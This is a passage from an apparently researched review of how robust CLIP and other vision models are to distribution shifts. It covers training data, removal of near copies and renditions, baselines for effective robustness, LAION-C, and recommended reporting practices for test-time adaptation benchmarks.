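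*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports a similar split. CLIP models had higher effective robustness than standard ImageNet models on all seven natural shifts in the study, and positive relative robustness on all but ImageNet-V2. A zero-shot CLIP model may therefore lose less accuracy than expected on ImageNet-V2 but still be no more accurate there than a standard model.

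### What fitting to ImageNet does to the gain

The linear probe raised CLIP's accuracy by 9.2 points on the original images and 5.8 points on ImageNet-V2 but lowered it on the other four sets, the same pattern as with PE-Core-G. (On ObjectNet, 2.3 of the 6.1 points lost are instead due to the zero-shot model's use of class names adapted to that set.) *CLIP*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, compares ordinary classifiers to students who study only past exam papers.

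Even on ImageNet-V2, where the probe raised CLIP's accuracy, it removed almost all of CLIP's effective robustness. Zero-shot CLIP scores 76.2% on ImageNet. The probit trend for ordinary networks predicts 64.5% on ImageNet-V2 at that accuracy, and zero-shot CLIP scores 5.6 points higher. The fitted CLIP scores 85.4% on ImageNet. The trend then predicts about 75.5% on ImageNet-V2, and the fitted CLIP exceeds that by less than one point.

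Unlike a linear probe, fine-tuning changes the image network itself. According to *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), fine-tuning CLIP models on ImageNet lowers their robustness but leaves a significant part of it. Training on ImageNet therefore doesn't erase everything CLIP learned from the web.

### Data, language or loss?

CLIP differs from a ResNet-101 in so many ways that we can't tell from its scores alone which difference matters. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the phrases used at test time, and the contrastive loss, which rewards a network for matching images with their captions.

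To isolate the effect of captions, they needed images with both captions and class labels. They traced 463,622 of ImageNet's training images back to Flickr and recovered the photographers' titles, descriptions and tags. This text includes the class name for 94% of the images. They then trained one ResNet-50 to match images with captions, as CLIP does, and another to predict the labels of the same images. The first reached 31.5% accuracy on the original validation set and the second 48.7%, but both kinds of model followed roughly the same trend between accuracy on that set and accuracy on the shifted sets. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness. So training on captions did not make models more robust when the images came from ImageNet.

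Next, Fang and colleagues removed most of the language from YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures that does make CLIP more robust when used for training. They started from a network that had learned from these pictures without text, using SimCLR, a method that matches altered copies of the same image. They then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million pictures whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class, using that name as the label.

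| Training on YFCC-15M | Original images | Average on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then class labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two models have similar effective robustness, well above that of ImageNet models. The contrastive loss isn't the cause either, because networks trained with such losses on ImageNet alone had little or no effective robustness. Taori's and Miller's teams had already shown that reducing the number of images by training on a random part of a dataset moves a model along the trend but not off it.

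Effective robustness can also rise while a model gets worse. In the experiment on phrases, some of the more than one hundred phrasings raised effective robustness, but only by making CLIP less accurate. Fang and colleagues got the same effect by mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses. For example, an ordinary network that scores 76% on the original images and 64% on ImageNet-V2 would score about 38% and 32% if it guessed at random on half of the images. The trend predicts 28% on ImageNet-V2 for a model that scores 38% on the original images, so guessing would raise the network's effective robustness by about four points while halving its accuracy.

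That leaves the kind of images as the main cause. The result is convincing for models of this size, though they are far less accurate than OpenAI's CLIP. It is also broad, because "the kind of images" covers everything about a dataset. A web collection might help because its photographs are more varied, or because it contains the test's drawings or similar ones.

### Taking out the near copies

Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for copies of test images. Across 35 test datasets, a median of 2.2% of the images also appeared in the training data, and this overlap raised accuracy by at most 0.6 points on any dataset. But a training image can help a lot without being a copy, for example if it is a different sketch of the same breed of dog.

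Mayilvahanan's 2023 study therefore removed similar images too. The researchers used a CLIP network to turn each image into a list of numbers, and measured the similarity s of two images by how closely their lists agree. CLIP recognised 35% of the sketches that had no close match in LAION-200M and up to 69% of those with a near copy there. This alone is weak evidence that close matches raise accuracy, because common objects are both easier to recognise and more likely to have a close match.

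For a fairer test, they made LAION as unlike the test images as ImageNet is. For each test image t, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and then deleted every LAION image x that was more similar still:

delete x if s(t, x) > max s(t, z), over all z in ImageNet's training set

They added ImageNet's training images to LAION-200M, so that the closest match was equally close in both collections, and trained a small CLIP model (ViT-B/32) from scratch on the images left after deletion. The table's second column shows how many images they deleted for each test set alone. For the last column, they deleted the close matches for all six sets at once, which removed 12.4 million images.

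| Test set | Images deleted for this set | Accuracy before | After deleting for this set | After deleting for all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 377,340 | 68.7% | 68.6% | 68.1% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 274,325 | 59.7% | 59.8% | 58.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 138,852 | 23.3% | 23.0% | 22.2% |
| ObjectNet | 266,025 | 44.0% | 43.7% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 5,735,749 | 72.9% | 69.5% | 67.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 50.2% | 44.8% | 44.1% |

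Only the scores on the rendition sets fell by more than about a point, and even there CLIP kept most of its advantage. It still scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, where an ordinary ImageNet model with the same accuracy on the original test set would score about 14%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's robustness.

Deleting the sketches of dogs that resemble a test image leaves sketches of cats, cars and other dogs in the training data. The researchers acknowledged that CLIP could still learn from these how sketching changes the appearance of objects in general, and combine that with its knowledge of photographed dogs.

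### Taking out every rendition

The 2024 study also removed this possibility. The researchers sorted 19,000 random LAION images by hand into natural images, renditions and ambiguous cases, mainly according to whether a picture keeps fine texture. They used 13,000 of these to train a classifier that sorted the rest of the data, and set it strictly enough that about 98% of the images it accepted as natural were correct. This gave them LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. Using the same classifier, they found that at least 6.4% of the images left after the earlier deletions, about 12 million, were still renditions.

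They then trained CLIP ViT-B/32 models on four collections of equal size. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets, such as photographs in ImageNet-R. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets, which include some from DomainNet, another collection of photographs, paintings and sketches.

| Training data (57 million images) | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
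| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random part of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images swapped for renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images swapped for renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

Accuracy on renditions falls by more than half when the training data contain none. The cautious sorting that removed renditions also threw out many photographs and might have left an unusually narrow selection, but this can't explain the loss, because swapping renditions into the same selection restores the accuracy. The loss was also about the same for collections of 4 million and 57 million images, so there is no sign that more photographs would make up for it.

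Mayilvahanan and colleagues say that web-scale training creates only an "illusion" of generalising to new domains. This is largely right for renditions. If anything, the experiment understates the effect, since 2% of 57 million is more than a million images, and some of those may be renditions that the filtering missed.

But the conclusion does not hold for the other test sets. On ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, models trained without renditions had about as much effective robustness as those trained on ordinary LAION data. Something else about web photographs must produce that gain, perhaps their greater variety of angles, settings and objects. No one has yet tested this by removing, for example, every photograph of an object at an odd angle. Mayilvahanan's team pointed out in 2023 that it is unclear what to remove for a set like ImageNet-A, whose images share no common style.

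Photographs and renditions also complement each other as training data. The more photographs a model had trained on, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Models do learn something from photographs that helps with renditions, but much less than CLIP's scores had suggested.

### Robust compared with which test set?

Effective robustness is measured relative to accuracy on the original ImageNet validation set, which comes from the same distribution as an ImageNet model's training data. CLIP was trained on data from the web, so for CLIP the usual calculation compares accuracy on two test sets that both differ in distribution from the training data. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed how much this matters.

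An invented example shows the problem. Both models score 58% on a new test set.

| | ImageNet test | Web test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on ImageNet | 70% | 40% | 58% |
| Model trained on web images | 60% | 50% | 58% |

The web model seems more robust when the ImageNet test is the baseline, since it loses only 2 points and the first model loses 12. If the baseline is the web test instead, the first model seems more robust, since it gains 18 points and the web model only 8. Each model looks more robust when the baseline is a test on which it does badly.

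Shi and colleagues found this reversal in real models. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC-15M, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted set. The YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models' trend when ImageNet was the reference, but mostly below it when the reference was a test set made from YFCC images.

Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both references at once. If x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on a test set from the other training source, the baseline becomes

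logit β(x, y) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

which is a flat plane through the dots instead of a line. Effective robustness is the height of a model above or below this plane. The next table compares 37 ImageNet models with 14 CLIP models that had trained on 15 million LAION images. The values are average effective robustness in percentage points. (Shi and colleagues fitted each baseline to both groups and to models trained on mixtures of the two datasets, which is why the ImageNet models are below zero in the first column.)

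| Shifted set | ImageNet models, one reference | LAION models, one reference | ImageNet models, two references | LAION models, two references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | −1.2 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-R | −9.5 | 9.5 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −7.6 | 8.7 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| ObjectNet | −1.9 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Average | −5.1 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The LAION models lead by 11 points on average with one reference accuracy, but the lead disappears when a second is added. The second reference also makes the predictions far more accurate. For ImageNet-R, R² rises from 0.22 to 0.98.

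Adding a term to a baseline never worsens how well it fits the models it was estimated from, so a more informative test uses models left out of the fit. In that test, with the extra term, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3 for larger OpenCLIP models trained on LAION, though 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

In Shi's figures, with ImageNet as the only reference, CLIP models trained on LAION averaged 6.0 points before fine-tuning on ImageNet and −1.3 after, compared with −5.1 for the ImageNet models. They kept about a third of their lead after fine-tuning. WiSE-FT, which averages a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, kept much more, with 8.3 points using one reference and 4.7 using two.

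Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are not more robust than standard classifiers. This is true by their new measure, which is narrower than its name suggests. The LAION test set consists of held-out web images, which presumably include drawings, as LAION itself does. A model's accuracy on it therefore already reflects how well the model handles drawings, and subtracting the prediction removes that skill from the result. The LAION models still recognise far more renditions than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy, but the second reference shows that this is about what one would expect from their training data.

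The method also requires a test set from each model's training source. Nobody outside OpenAI can make one for the original CLIP, and the same problem arises for most commercial models.

### Tests that try to lie outside the web

Another response is to build a test that even web data don't cover. Li and colleagues did this in 2025 with *LAION-C*, which they designed to replace ImageNet-C. They had searched LAION for each family of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar pictures, including blurred, noisy and snowy ones. For the new test they invented six distortions that they expected to be very rare online:

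- Mosaic rebuilds the image from small pictures of matching colour.
- Glitched shifts horizontal strips of the image and their colours.
- Vertical Lines redraws the image as bent line segments.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers pastes patches of other images over it.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

They applied each distortion at five strengths to 273 validation images from each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, for a total of 131,040 test images. At the strongest setting, either people or a standard vision transformer can do no better than guess.

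The Fréchet distance from LAION, this time calculated from a CLIP network's features, is about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. The researchers also take the lower scores on LAION-C as a sign that it is further from the training data. That is weaker evidence, because they tuned the distortions to be difficult, and a picture can be hard to recognise even when the training data contain many like it.

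Including a shift in the training data makes a high score possible but does not guarantee it, which is a problem for the argument from familiarity. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, measured the accuracy of a zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 at 66.7% on the original images, 74.0% on ImageNet-R and only 25.5% on ImageNet-C. The ImageNet-C figure may be lower than a full average would be, because studies of this kind often use only the strongest corruptions. Still, the model does badly on noisy and blurred photographs, though it has surely seen many of them, while it does well on renditions. One possible reason is that captions usually name what a drawing shows, but noise can destroy the detail a model needs, however familiar the noise is.

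Li's team tested 58 vision models on LAION-C, most of them trained on web data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, along with two multimodal language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The vision models' scores varied much more on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, where most of the recent models had reached similar scores. The distortions were difficult for both language models, but these date from 2024, so the result shows little about their successors. Their developers haven't published the training images, so outsiders can't check how unfamiliar the distortions were.

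In a laboratory experiment, 19 people classified distorted images in 11,400 trials, with 2.5 seconds to look at each image. The best models matched or beat the best of these people, though people might have done better with more time. This result is hard to explain if web-trained models do well only on what they have already seen. Either broad training helps them cope with new distortions, or the distortions are less new to them than they seem.

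### Breadth as a route to robustness

For many purposes it doesn't matter whether a model generalises to drawings or has simply seen plenty of them in training. Someone sorting a museum's collection needs a classifier that recognises paintings, and zero-shot CLIP is far better at this than any ImageNet-trained network with the same accuracy on the original ImageNet test set. Fang and colleagues conclude from their experiments that designing better datasets is a promising and neglected way to make models robust. Changing the data improved scores on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, which years of changes to training methods had barely moved.

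People recognise sketches easily, but they have looked at picture books since early childhood, so their success does not show that they can generalise from photographs alone. It seems odd to discount a model's robustness because its training data were varied when we do not discount people's robustness for the same reason.

A larger training set is not necessarily a broader one. Zimmerli and colleagues found that most CLIP models in their comparison were less robust than the size of their training data would suggest, which they attribute to the uneven quality of web images. A Swin transformer trained only on the full ImageNet collection had an average failure rate of 16.8%, compared with 27.9% for contrastive models such as CLIP, though differences in size and design also affect this comparison.

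The objection to relying on broad training data is that nobody can collect examples of a shift they haven't thought of. CLIP learned to read printed text in images, yet it recognised only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, an easy test on which people score 99.75%. Radford and colleagues found almost no pictures like these digits among the 400 million in its training data. They concede that CLIP does little to solve brittle generalisation and is instead meant to avoid the problem by training on so much data that nearly everything is familiar.

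Both sides can accept all of these results because they are asking different questions. A web-trained model's score on ImageNet-R is good evidence of how well it will recognise other renditions, but poor evidence of how it will handle a kind of image that its training data lack. For a network trained only on ImageNet, the score was evidence of how it would handle such images.

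## What to report when testing robustness

Researchers should report a separate score for every test set, next to accuracy on the original images. Many recent papers instead emphasise one average, especially papers on test-time adaptation, which uses the unlabelled test images to adjust a trained model or its predictions. These papers usually start from CLIP ViT-B/16, a mid-sized model from 2021, and average its scores on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

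### What an average hides

*MINT* (Yi, Pan and colleagues, 2025) raised this average from 57.2% to 63.1% by building up a memory from the test images. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (Modi, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gained almost ten points with LQN, a small network that learns to imitate CLIP's internal features on each test image. Huang and colleagues ran more than 20 methods under one procedure, including TPS, which adjusts the numbers that represent each class name, and BCA, which keeps updating its estimates of what each class looks like and how common it is.

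The table gives each method's gain over unadapted CLIP in percentage points. The last column is the gain on ImageNet-A divided by the sum of the four gains.

| Method | V2 | A | R | Sketch | Average | Share from ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINT | 5.0 | 12.0 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 5.9 | 50% |
| TPS | 3.2 | 10.6 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 45% |
| LQN | 10.4 | 13.0 | 9.2 | 6.6 | 9.8 | 33% |
| BCA | 2.2 | 8.2 | 1.3 | −10.3 | 0.4 | – |

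Half of MINT's average gain comes from ImageNet-A, where a model can improve just by getting better at finding small objects. MINT may get better at this because it takes 64 random crops of each image and learns from the tenth with the most confident predictions. But LQN also gains most on ImageNet-A, and it uses no crops. BCA's average gain of 0.4 points includes a large gain on ImageNet-A and an even larger loss on sketches.

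In the following invented example, one method helps only on ImageNet-A and the other helps equally on all four sets.

| Test set | Before | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 60% | 60% | 65% |
| ImageNet-A | 50% | 70% | 55% |
| ImageNet-R | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 45% | 45% | 50% |
| Average | 57.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |

A paper could describe either method as a five-point gain in robustness, although the first makes no difference on three of the four sets.

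The weight each test set gets in a combined score also matters. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch both consist of renditions and make up half of the usual average, and ImageNet-R contains some of ImageNet-Sketch's images. *MoETTA* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) pools images from ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A and reports a single accuracy. ImageNet-C has 750,000 images at the one strength *MoETTA* uses, so if the pool contains every image, ImageNet-C makes up about 90% of it and ImageNet-A less than 1%. A 20-point gain on ImageNet-A would then raise the score by only 0.2 points.

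Anyone who reports an average should say exactly which test sets it includes. Huang and colleagues report an average of 63.0% for TPS in their table and 64.5% in their text. The figures differ because the second includes the original ImageNet images.

Reporting accuracy on the original images also lets readers see how much of a gain on a shifted test set comes from better classification in general. TPS raises accuracy on the original images from unadapted CLIP's 66.7% to 70.3%. For ordinary networks, each extra point on the original images brings about 1.1 points on ImageNet-V2, so one would expect TPS to gain about 4.0 points there, but it gains 3.2. TPS is more accurate than unadapted CLIP on ImageNet-V2, but this gain is not evidence that it is more robust to the shift. Yi and colleagues leave the original images out of their main comparison, so readers can't make the same check for MINT.

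Separate scores also make odd results easier to spot. LQN scores 73.1% on the original images and 71.2% on ImageNet-V2, a drop of 1.9 points, while the much stronger PE-Core-G loses about five points. LQN's small drop would be remarkable if correct, so it needs checking. The check should include which of the three versions of ImageNet-V2 the researchers used, since the choice can change a score by 14 points.

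Small leads over other methods need similar care. Yi and colleagues report that MINT's average is 0.36 points higher than that of the next-best method, ZERO, but MINT is ahead on only two of the four sets. They report an average of 62.8% for ZERO, while Huang and colleagues measured 60.9%. On ImageNet-A, the two figures for ZERO differ by more than five points. A lead of 0.36 points means little when two teams' averages for the same method differ by almost two points, so researchers should rerun competing methods under their own procedure and publish the settings.

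### Two meanings of effective robustness

Taori and colleagues measure effective robustness as a distance above the baseline trend, but Ponnock uses the same term for accuracy on the shifted test set divided by accuracy on the original. The two measures can rank the same models differently. The next table compares zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 and PE-Core-G on ImageNet-V2, using the probit trend for ordinary networks.

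| | CLIP ViT-B/16 | PE-Core-G |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 66.7% | 85.4% |
| ImageNet-V2 accuracy | 60.9% | 80.2% |
| Ratio | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Trend's prediction | 54.5% | 75.5% |
| Distance above the trend | +6.4 points | +4.7 points |

PE-Core-G is more robust by the ratio and CLIP is more robust by the distance. The ratio favours accurate models because it rises along the trend itself. An ordinary network with CLIP's original accuracy would have a ratio of 0.82, and one with PE-Core-G's would have 0.88, although neither has any special robustness. (Both models learned from web images, so a second reference set would probably shrink both distances.)

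The same reversal occurs in Ponnock's own results. The networks that started from pretrained weights were more robust by the ratio than the ones that copied attention maps in all three pairs of runs, but the copying network was more robust by the distance in two of the three. Among the copying networks, the correlation with training length was 0.98 for the ratio and between −0.56 and −0.85 for the distance, depending on which models defined the trend.

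A practical advantage of the ratio is that it can be calculated without fitting a trend. Ponnock had only 24 models, with original accuracies between 82% and 90%, and a line fitted over such a narrow range is uncertain. The two definitions rank models the same way when their original accuracy is equal, so it is often best to compare models at equal accuracy. Ponnock did this by saving each network every five epochs (passes through the training data) and pairing versions with nearly equal accuracy. At the highest accuracy that both kinds of network reached, their ratios differed by no more than 0.005.

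A third measure is the drop in points from original to shifted accuracy, which can grow even when shifted accuracy improves. In tests by Huang and colleagues, a method called OnZeta raised CLIP's average accuracy on the four shifted sets by 2.7 points but raised its original accuracy by 4.4, so the drop grew from 9.5 to 11.3 points. A paper should therefore report both accuracies and the formula it uses, so that readers can calculate the other measures.

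### Which claims each kind of test set supports

A test set's construction limits what a researcher can conclude from a score on it.

| Construction | A score can show | A score can't show on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Replication (ImageNet-V2) | How sensitive accuracy is to the way people collect and label images | Whether photographs in general have changed |
| Filtered set (ImageNet-A) | Whether a model shares the failures of the filter's generation | How common those failures are |
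| Controlled set (ObjectNet) | Whether a named factor, such as viewpoint, changes accuracy | Whether those factors explain the whole drop from ImageNet |
| Renditions (ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch) | Whether a model recognises the classes in other media | Whether it could have learned this from photographs alone |
| Corruptions (ImageNet-C) | How well a model withstands a known kind of damage | Whether it is robust to natural shifts |

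A filtered set is useful for finding mistakes that many models of one period share. Estimating how often they occur takes a random sample of the photographs from before the filtering. Suppose the filter model fails on 10% of a collection, and a new model gets 60% of those failures and 97% of the other photographs right. The new model's accuracy on the collection is

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 97% = 93.3%

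Nobody could work this out from the 60% alone, so the makers of a filtered test set should also publish a labelled random sample of the unfiltered photographs.

For a controlled set, the most informative results are comparisons within the set, such as scores for the same class seen from above and from the side. For a replication, researchers should report how the makers matched the new images to the originals, and ideally give scores for several selection rules. For corruptions, they should report a score for each type and strength, because the average depends on which types the makers happened to include.

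Good results on one kind of test set may not carry over to another, so the method a paper recommends can depend on which kind of shift it tests. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a method called R-TPT raised CLIP's average accuracy on the four natural sets by 2.4 points but lowered its accuracy on corrupted images from 25.5% to 4.5%. Another method, DeYO, raised accuracy on corrupted images to 35.0% but added less than one point on the natural sets.

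### Matching classes and stating what the model has seen

Researchers should measure original accuracy on only the classes in the shifted set. Huang and colleagues instead subtract shifted scores from accuracy on all 1,000 classes. By that calculation, CLIP is 7.3 points better at recognising renditions than ordinary photographs, mostly because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes. Ponnock's networks covered 100 classes, of which 15 appear in ImageNet-A and 19 in ImageNet-R. Ponnock recalculated original accuracy on the shared classes for each comparison.

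A paper should also name the training data and say whether they contain the kind of shift being tested. For a rendition set, it helps to estimate how many drawings the training data contain and to search them for near copies of the test images. If a company has not published its training data, the paper should say that nobody outside the company can tell whether the shift was new to the model.

Papers should also report the effect of extra training stages. Modi and colleagues tested a second version of LQN that first learns from the features of DINOv2, which raised the average on the shifted sets from 66.9% to 68.5%. They report the two versions separately, so readers can see what the extra stage adds.

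With test-time adaptation, the model also learns from the test images. LQN resets for each image, while MINT keeps what it has learned from earlier ones. MINT's score may therefore depend on the order of the images and on whether they all come from the same kind of shift. Keeping changes from one image to the next can also greatly reduce accuracy. TPT normally resets after every image. When Huang and colleagues removed the reset, its accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images and ended near 3%.

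Finally, a method may help one starting model much more than another. LQN raised the average score on the shifted sets by 9.8 points for CLIP ViT-B/16, 5.7 for the larger CLIP ViT-L/14 and only 3.4 for SigLIP. SigLIP had plenty of room to improve on ImageNet-A, where it scored 45.3% before adaptation and 48.7% after. Results on a single model from 2021 are therefore a poor guide to how much a method would help current models.

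### Sampling error, repeated runs and tuning

Small test sets give uncertain scores. For a model with 60% accuracy, the 95% margins of error are:

| Test set | Images | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 1,109 | ±2.9 points |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | ±1.1 points |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | ±1.0 points |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | ±0.6 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | ±0.4 points |

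Comparisons between two models on the same images can be more precise, because the images that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. If only the first model is right on b images and only the second on c images, out of n in total, the margin for the difference is roughly

1.96 · √(b + c) / n

Suppose that, on ImageNet-A, only the first model is right on 400 images and only the second is right on 350. The first model leads by 50 images, or 0.7 points, but the margin of error is also 0.7 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. Treating the two scores as independent would give a margin of about 1.6 points. Researchers can calculate the smaller margin only if they have each model's answer for every image, which is a good reason to publish the answers.

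Testing on fewer classes gives a larger margin of error. Ponnock used only 15 classes of ImageNet-A, and the margin for the difference between two networks was about 2.6 points, nearly as large as some of the differences. Ponnock calculated this margin with a bootstrap, which redraws the test images at random many times and recalculates the difference each time.

This margin covers only the choice of test images, and training adds more randomness. Ponnock trained three copying networks that differed only in their random starting point. A rule stopped training when accuracy seemed to level off, after 145, 220 and 290 epochs. Original accuracy ranged from 82.5% to 88.0%. Training each method several times is therefore as important as using a large test set. Fan and colleagues ran each adaptation method with three random seeds and reported the spread.

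Tuning on the shifted test sets also undermines the result. Yi and colleagues tried different memory sizes, prompt lengths and network layers for MINT on ImageNet-A, and their main experiments use the values that did best. ImageNet-A then accounted for half of MINT's average gain. Fan and colleagues likewise searched for good settings on a mixture of ImageNet-C images that they also used as a test. Neither paper shows how much this tuning raised the scores, but settings can have a large effect. Huang and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, moved accuracy by up to 5.3 points for TPT and 7.1 for TPS.

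Ponnock avoided this problem by making every choice on original images and scoring each finished network on the shifted sets only once. If a method can't be tuned without shifted images, researchers should set some aside for tuning, as ImageNet-C does with four extra corruptions. These images must not overlap with the test images. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R overlap, so researchers who tune on ImageNet-Sketch should not report ImageNet-R as an unseen set.

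### When to rebuild a filtered set

A filtered set needs rebuilding when it no longer separates the models that people want to compare. ImageNet-A has reached this point for the best models, because the gap between MoE-ViE-H and PE-Core-G is about as large as the margin of error on either score. CLIP ViT-B/16 scores 48%, so models at that level still have plenty of room to improve on the set. Taori and colleagues' example of SWAG, a language test that BERT nearly solved within two months, suggests that makers of filtered sets should plan for new versions from the start.

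A new version of a model-filtered test set should use several current models from unrelated families as filters, so that the set doesn't mostly reflect one model's weaknesses. Its makers should name and date the filter models and mark them and closely related models in any ranking, since their scores are too low by design. They should also keep some strong models out of the filter as a fairer baseline.

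More accurate filter models make checking the labels harder, because wrong labels account for a larger share of their failures. If 1% of the photographs have wrong labels and all of them are counted as failures, they make up about 9% of the failures when the model classifies 90% of the correctly labelled photographs correctly, and about 34% when it classifies 98% correctly.

Researchers should keep reporting scores on the old version, because scores on the two versions are not on the same scale. If a chart of progress switched from ImageNet-A to ImageNet-Hard, the score of CLIP ViT-L/14, the model used to filter ImageNet-Hard, would seem to fall from 71.3% to 1.9%. To relate the two sets of scores, researchers can test the same varied group of models on both versions, including models unrelated to either filter.

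Testing on an old set can also show that a new model has lost an ability that earlier ones had. A future model that scored 95% on the original images but only 60% on ImageNet-A would be worth investigating, even though ImageNet-A scores no longer distinguish the best models. Some older models will no longer be available to run on a new set, so their published scores on the old one will be the only way to compare them with later models.
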